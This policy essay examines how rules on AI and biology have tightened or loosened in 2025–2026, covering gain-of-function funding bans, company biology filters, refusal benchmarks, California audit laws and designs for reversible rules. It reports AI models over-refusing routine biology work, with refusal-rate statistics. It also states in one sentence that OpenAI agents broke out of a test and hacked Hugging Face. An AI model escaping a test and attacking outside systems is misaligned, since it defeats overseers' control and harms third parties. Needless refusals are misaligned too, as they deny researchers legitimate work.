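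The order suspended federal funding for such research one day before a stricter 2024 review policy was due to start. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy when Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

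The suspension continues until the funding agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the new reviews. They have up to 180 days to issue the guidance, so a stopgap that should have lasted about four months could last 20 months. It stayed without anyone having to argue for an extension, because the work needed to end it was unfinished, much as BioWatch stayed while its replacements failed.

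The new policy is stricter than the order in some respects and more precise in others. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. They may fund borderline projects only after review by an independent panel, which should take no more than 90 days. Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from a limited list of germs to an approach based on the likely consequences of the research. This approach could catch hazards the list missed, but it gives cautious reviewers more discretion.

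The policy, the broadest federal rule on dangerous biology, exempts purely computational research, including the development of biological models and software, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy does apply to laboratory work if a scientist plans to make something dangerous that a computer designed. An interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

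A later president could revoke the order on the first day in office because it is not a law. A House bill from June 2025 would make it law. The bill's purpose, according to congress.wiki, is to make the order's protections more durable. If the bill passed, the four-year review in the July policy would matter more, because officials could recommend changes that only Congress could make.

### What has loosened and what has tightened

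| Date | Change | Direction | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Trump suspends funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | Tighter | Laboratory accidents |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats a model as "High" for biology and adds safeguards | Tighter | Precaution |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development | Looser | Competitors would carry on |
| April 2026 | OpenAI offers a specialised biology model to vetted organisations | Looser for them | Faster research |
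| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords its novel-weapons threshold | Probably looser | Clarification |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked | Tighter | A more capable model |
| July 2026 | White House bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | Tighter | Risks that outweigh benefits |
| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows its biology filters | Looser | Fewer false alarms |
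| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI widen access for vetted biologists | Looser for them | Useful research |

None of the five changes towards looser rules followed a finding that the threat had fallen.

The most important of them is probably the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not adequately protect them before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". A board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", although such a pledge is meant to bind the company.

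The company's argument has some merit. If a rival would build an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, one company's pause might reduce the risk very little. But that depends on how soon the rival would catch up and how careful it would be, and a company that wants to keep selling models is badly placed to judge either. The new policy includes roadmaps, risk reports and outside reviews, which might make the company's decisions easier to check, but none of them commits it to stop. The company loosened its rule as the assessed threat rose, which is the reverse of a ratchet.

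Anthropic published three more versions by 26 May. When a company revises a voluntary policy four times in about three months, outdated rules are unlikely to persist through neglect, but the policy may not last long enough to restrain anyone.

### Complaints from biologists

When Fable 5's filters flagged a question as touching on a restricted area of biology, they passed it to Claude Opus 5 or an earlier, less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers, who learned of the rerouting after the launch. At the launch, Anthropic had advertised the model's value for drug discovery and acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

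Biologists have complained about other companies' models too. *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* describes how safeguards hindered research meant to prevent disease. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a scientist on OpenAI's forum complains of more than a year of unpredictable refusals of routine work. The post argues that broad restrictions hurt researchers in countries such as Brazil most, because they already have less access to software, materials and institutional support.

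Two sets of tests differ on how often AI models wrongly refuse biology requests. In *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, which sells software to biologists, gave models 61 routine research tasks and 46 that imitated threats. The models refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threatening ones. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the worst answered 75%. Wrong refusals mostly involved questions close to dangerous subjects.

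The tests probably measure different things. LatchBio asked the models to carry out research tasks, while SecureBio asked them plainly harmless questions. A student or patient may therefore rarely be refused, while a professional virologist is refused all the time. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, and neither measured how often refusals stop research rather than send the scientist to another tool.

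Even a quite accurate filter will produce many false alarms when dangerous questions are rare. If 100 of every million biology questions are dangerous, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest will block 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones. Reducing the false alarms by 85% would leave about 7,500. The filter would still catch the same 95 dangerous questions if it had become better at telling the two kinds apart, but fewer if the company had merely made it less sensitive.

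On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced a reduction of this size. It had rewritten the filter's rules with advice from inside and outside the company, retrained it, and checked that it would "generally" still stop harmful questions and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes. In the company's own tests, the new filter passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. In September the company described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. Nobody outside the company has published a test of how many dangerous questions the new filter misses.

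As with the shoe rule, the stated reason for the change was a better tool rather than a smaller danger. But Anthropic had planned to start with a very broad filter and narrow it later, because building a precise one first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. An agency that did the same with a security rule would start strict, measure how many harmless people the rule stopped, and narrow it within weeks.

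The August change did little for professional biologists. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional research or drug development. In response to biologists' complaints, the company worked with the US government to develop the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for research.

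OpenAI took a similar course. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented a specialised biology model in April, and on 11 September the company opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. Another tier, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets approved organisations use the company's main models for biology after explaining who they are and what they plan to do.

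Vetting lets a company relax a rule for the people least likely to misuse the access, as PreCheck did for airline passengers. It works less well for scientists without a well-known employer, and a professional background doesn't guarantee good intentions, since the five cases in September involved scientists. Access to Mythos 5.1 was limited at launch to certain US organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the US government over access for others in the US and abroad.

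## How each mechanism would act on AI-biology rules

No AI-biology rule has yet been through a clear and lasting fall in the assessed threat, so we can only infer whether these rules would loosen after one from other fields and a few episodes in 2026. Company rules would probably respond differently from public rules, because companies lose customers when they refuse too many harmless questions, a pressure government agencies don't face.

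### Blame against lost customers

People who use AI models can switch to another model, whereas air passengers who resented the ban on small knives could not choose another screening agency. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's refusal test, compares 52 models. The strictest and laxest models' refusal rates on dangerous biology questions differed by more than 90 percentage points. A biologist or an attacker refused by one model can often try another.

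Companies can respond quickly to complaints. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it had hidden limits on helping people develop advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic soon decided to make the limits visible, and quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The limits did not concern biology, and Anthropic disclosed them rather than lifting them. Still, Anthropic faced a kind of pressure from paying customers that no airport official did.

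In an invented example, a company's filter stops one biological attack in ten, and an attack would do $1 trillion of harm. If the company removed the filter and an attack followed, there is a 0.5 chance that people would blame the company, which would cost it $20 billion. The company gains from removing the filter if

yearly income won back > 0.5 × $20 billion × (yearly chance of attack)

and the public gains if

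yearly benefit to everyone > 0.1 × $1 trillion × (yearly chance of attack)

| Questions the filter blocks | Income the company wins back | Benefit to everyone, including the company | Company removes the filter below | Public would want it removed below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health | $40 million | $100 million | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Specialist virology | $5 million | $100 million | 0.05% | 0.1% |

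The company drops the everyday filter too readily because it can't lose more than it is worth, while the public could lose 50 times that amount. It keeps the virology filter too long because there are few virologists and most of the value of their research goes to people who aren't the company's customers.

Anthropic's conduct fits both rows. It soon narrowed its filter on everyday biology but kept it on specialist questions. However, it would have done the same if it cared only about safety, because specialist questions are more dangerous.

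Investigators might also assign blame more accurately to a company than to an airport official. If the company keeps records of what users asked, investigators could check whether the old filter would have stopped the questions that mattered. The earlier calculation for the hypothetical official suggests that more accurate blame would remove much of the excess caution. But the records might not settle much. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and an attacker could ask many of the same questions, and that an attacker can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks.

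Better techniques also let a company loosen its restrictions without claiming the danger has fallen. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the model was as safe as one trained to refuse and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

Officials in charge of public rules have no customers to win back by loosening them. If the White House lifted its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, one identifiable person would have to sign the order, and only a small number of virologists would benefit. Their thanks could not match what Noem received for ending the shoe rule. The blame asymmetry therefore probably applies in full to the research ban. In the late 1970s, NIH officials could point to scientists who had raised the alarm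 over gene splicing and were now withdrawing it. But if an AI company withdrew its own warnings about biology, critics would say it wanted to sell more.

### Local committees and AI-designed biology

Biosafety committees already review AI-designed DNA when a scientist wants to make it, because they cover synthetic genetic material however it was designed. The July 2026 federal policy exempts purely computational work, so committees would review the design stage only if the rules changed or institutions chose to have it reviewed.

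Some researchers want review to start earlier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing a model's capabilities, its intended use and any safer alternatives before a project begins and throughout its life. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on new data that could train an AI model to design more dangerous viruses. It sorts data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification.

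There is a technical case for such controls. Developers left viral data out of two biological models and found that the models did badly on tasks involving viruses. One of the models improved after a team trained it on human viruses.

The committees' record with laboratory work mostly suggests laxity, but Bloomfield and colleagues mention a closer precedent, the NIH committees that decide who may use human genetic data. These committees can take months, scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Committees that judged AI training data would have the same power to delay, and their members would know less about the subject. They seem likely to be too strict with unfamiliar projects and to approve routine ones too easily.

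Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate much of this. They want objective rules that leave little to local judgement, guaranteed deadlines, appeals to an independent body, and an arbiter that does not fund the research it regulates. The rules would apply to all scientists, including those without federal grants.

Software could replace some of the committees' judgement. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a program that screens AI-designed changes to genomes for five kinds of hazard, cites evidence for each decision, and has a measured limit on how often it wrongly refuses. The paper fully validates only one of the five checks against real outcomes, so for now the program appears more precise than it is.

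Committees may also gain influence without any new law. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before giving its scientists a less restricted service. A university with a well-run committee could find it easier to get access, which would give it a reason to keep the committee strict even if the threat declined.

### Who gains from the rules, and who objects

Companies that make DNA to order would bear the cost of the Senate's screening bill, but the bill would also force the rivals of those that already screen to pay for screening. Sellers of screening software would gain customers. These are inferences about motive, not evidence that either group has lobbied for the bill.

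A market for AI auditors is forming more visibly. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditing AI systems. SB 813 creates a commission to write standards, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register, from 2029 under the original timetable. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require companies to have an audit, but that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability if its AI does harm. Auditors must have no interest that would impair their objectivity about a client, but they may still want the rules to last.

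CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, making the moral argument for outside audits: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." In Yandle's terms, she is a Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and the auditors may be bootleggers, who profit from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the two laws, which Gizmodo described as industry-approved. A year earlier, Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, California's law on safety plans, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

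The fixed-cost argument is one possible explanation for the companies' support. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the income of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. However, SB 53 covers only certain developers of the most advanced models, and audits are voluntary, so the small company would not have to pay. The argument would be much stronger if California made audits compulsory and lowered the size at which its laws apply.

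The companies may also want protection from lawsuits, or a mild law that heads off a harsher one, or they may think that rules would help. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a well-placed safety standard can leave every regulated company better off, because it commits them all to a level of safety that none would reach alone. This matters for the ratchet because a company that supported a standard for this reason would want it to stay only while it was useful.

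The companies' support for regulation has limits. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that, in the same month, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

The rules burden the people on the other side. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that models often refused routine biology tasks because of suspicious words, yet missed dangers hidden in files describing proteins. Scientists can reasonably object to a filter that stops them and lets a careful attacker through. But their interests differ. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites interviews in which 74% of 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy wanted clearer standards.

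Supporters of open-weight models object on different grounds. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises their view that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access could speed up work on defences. It accepts both points but doubts that openness favours the defender in biology. Open-model developers might even support some rules. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if governments controlled the most dangerous data, there would be less reason to worry about releasing models.

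### Agencies with a stake in the threat

The best-placed federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department. The government reorganised and renamed it in 2025; it was previously the AI Safety Institute. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change, and that CAISI had extended them to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. Lewis would probably not have counted the reorganisation as the end of an agency. But CAISI's access to models depends on those agreements, so the companies or the president could end much of its work without Congress.

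California's new commission looks more secure because it is backed by a law. It covers AI safety standards in general, so it would still have work if the biological threat fell. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab also does medical research, which would give it a reason to continue.

All of these bodies are young, and Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure is highest in its first decade or so. The main rules would stay in force without these bodies, because the rules are in company policies, funding conditions and state laws. So for now, an AI-biology rule is more likely to outlive the agency that studies the danger than to survive because of it. Losing the agency would make the rule harder to revise, since the agency's tests are among the few things that could show that the threat had fallen.

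### Rules written after an incident

The US government has already restricted AI models in a hurry. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding of danger.

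The restriction lasted 18 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, Anthropic added a filter against one technique for finding and exploiting software flaws, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the company also had to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

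This resembles Higgs's partial retreat on a small scale, since the ban was lifted but some duties remained. Anthropic concedes that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, but the filter also blocks a known attack, so it may deserve to stay. Commercial pressure partly explains the speed of the retreat. The right to reimpose the ban probably helped too, because it made lifting the ban less risky for the official who signed.

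California's rules expanded after an attack that had nothing to do with biology. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Newsom signed the audit laws in September, and nine days later he issued an order that went much further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists proposals he asked experts to consider, including auditors stationed inside AI companies and an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models.

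A biological attack would probably lead to broader rules than today's. Proposals for auditors and shutoffs already exist, and an attack could prompt rules on chatbots even if the attacker had only asked one a few questions that didn't help. Similarly, the US set up BioWatch, an air-monitoring program, after the 2001 anthrax letters, although the program would probably not have detected them.

However, incidents do not always lead to tighter rules. Perez used two AI models to classify 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Most of the cases involved harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, and a database of failures will underrepresent successful stops. After the Hugging Face attack, the federal government and six companies signed a voluntary accord that contains nothing about halting an AI system.

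If officials order a halt, the law rarely sets out how to end it. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything, and none fully specified when operation may resume.

### Fear of permanence and fear of erosion

Some evidence supports the expectation that restrictions will become permanent. The federal suspension of gain-of-function funding has already outlasted its timetable, and a House bill would turn the order behind it into law. Bloomfield and colleagues worry more about rules that governments would improvise after an emergency than about early rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers computer chips that would enforce agreed rules on AI, and discusses users' fear that later updates might impose abusive rules.

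*The Closing Window* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if everyone agrees that they should. Advanced chips are spreading to more countries, researchers are learning to train models across scattered computers, and nobody could verify that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted. The paper is about AI development in general, but its argument also applies to a biological model once people have downloaded it.

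So far, company rules look more likely to erode than public restrictions on research. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development while it judged the danger to be rising, whereas no public rule in force has been loosened because of evidence that the threat had fallen.

The two fears also concern different kinds of decision. A company can restore a filter within days on a model it runs on its own computers, so there is little value in keeping an unneeded filter in case the threat returns, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. The two-threshold reasoning therefore implies that a company should narrow its filters fairly readily but demand much stronger evidence before it openly releases a capable biological model.

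### Designs that would make the rules reversible

| Design | What it mainly counters | What earlier cases suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Inaction after a crisis | Legislators have to decide, but the rule may lapse over an unrelated quarrel |
| Evidence for loosening, stated in advance | Blame | It helped the FDA lift its blood-donor exclusions, though years late |
| Thresholds set by an expert body | Deadlock in the legislature | NIH relaxed most gene-splicing rules within six years |
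| Independent reassessment | Industries and agencies with an interest in the rule | It changes little unless officials have to respond |
| Emergency rule that officials can only loosen | Partial retreat after a crisis | Nobody has tried it |

California has already put an end date on one AI rule, a four-year ban on chatbots in toys for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. An end date would be riskier for DNA screening, since one senator was able to end the chemical plant standards by blocking their renewal. Legislators could reduce that risk by having the law revert to a lighter version when it expires. For example, companies might no longer have to investigate every customer but still have to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences.

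If officials state in advance what evidence would justify lifting a rule, they can cite it in their defense if an attack follows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI companies' safety policies already often contain "if-then commitments", which trigger set responses when a model reaches a given level of capability. A matching commitment would name the result that allows a safeguard to be removed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an xAI policy that comes close. Under it, the company's models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and the need for some safeguards may depend on test results.

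The outcome then depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI judges that a test of practical virology knowledge is much more informative about the real danger than two other common tests. A laboratory trial would be better still, but it would have to be large. If 6.6% of volunteers finish without AI, as in the 2025 trial, a study needs roughly 600 to 800 people to detect a doubling of the odds four times out of five. That is four or five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. A company or government that promised to loosen its rules after a reassuring trial would have to fund a trial of that size.

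Bloomfield and colleagues propose a simpler trigger, which would lift controls on data about any germ causing a significant outbreak, because sharing the data quickly would then save lives. Nobody would have to argue during an epidemic about whether the threat had fallen.

Delegating the thresholds to experts lets them change a rule without a new law. This worked for NIH partly because scientists could test the danger and partly because the agency wanted the research to go ahead. The same freedom let Anthropic reword its own novel-weapons threshold shortly before a major release. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board that would regularly revisit its rules on data. Such a board would be a better holder of this power than a company or the agency that pays for the research.

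Independent reassessments have a poor record of changing policy when no one is required to act on them. GAO's doubts about BioWatch changed little, and Congress acted on the oversight board's report on phone records only when a deadline arrived. California's new audits will not solve this problem, because auditors will check whether a company complies with a rule, not whether the rule is still needed. A useful reassessment would have a paid outside body repeat the laboratory trials on current models, and would require whoever is responsible for the rule to publish a response within a few months.

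The proposal for rules that can only become more permissive comes from work on hardware guarantees. It is meant for the period after a major incident, when people agree that the danger is real but disagree about its size. Governments would start with strict limits on new AI chips and ease them as they learned more, and users would know that no later update could tighten the limits.

An emergency law on AI and biology could use the same idea without special chips. Officials could loosen the law by their own order but would need the legislature's consent to tighten it. That would reverse the bias in NIH's current guidelines, which make containment easier to raise than to lower. The drawback is that if the first version wasn't strict enough, officials would need a new law while the threat was growing.
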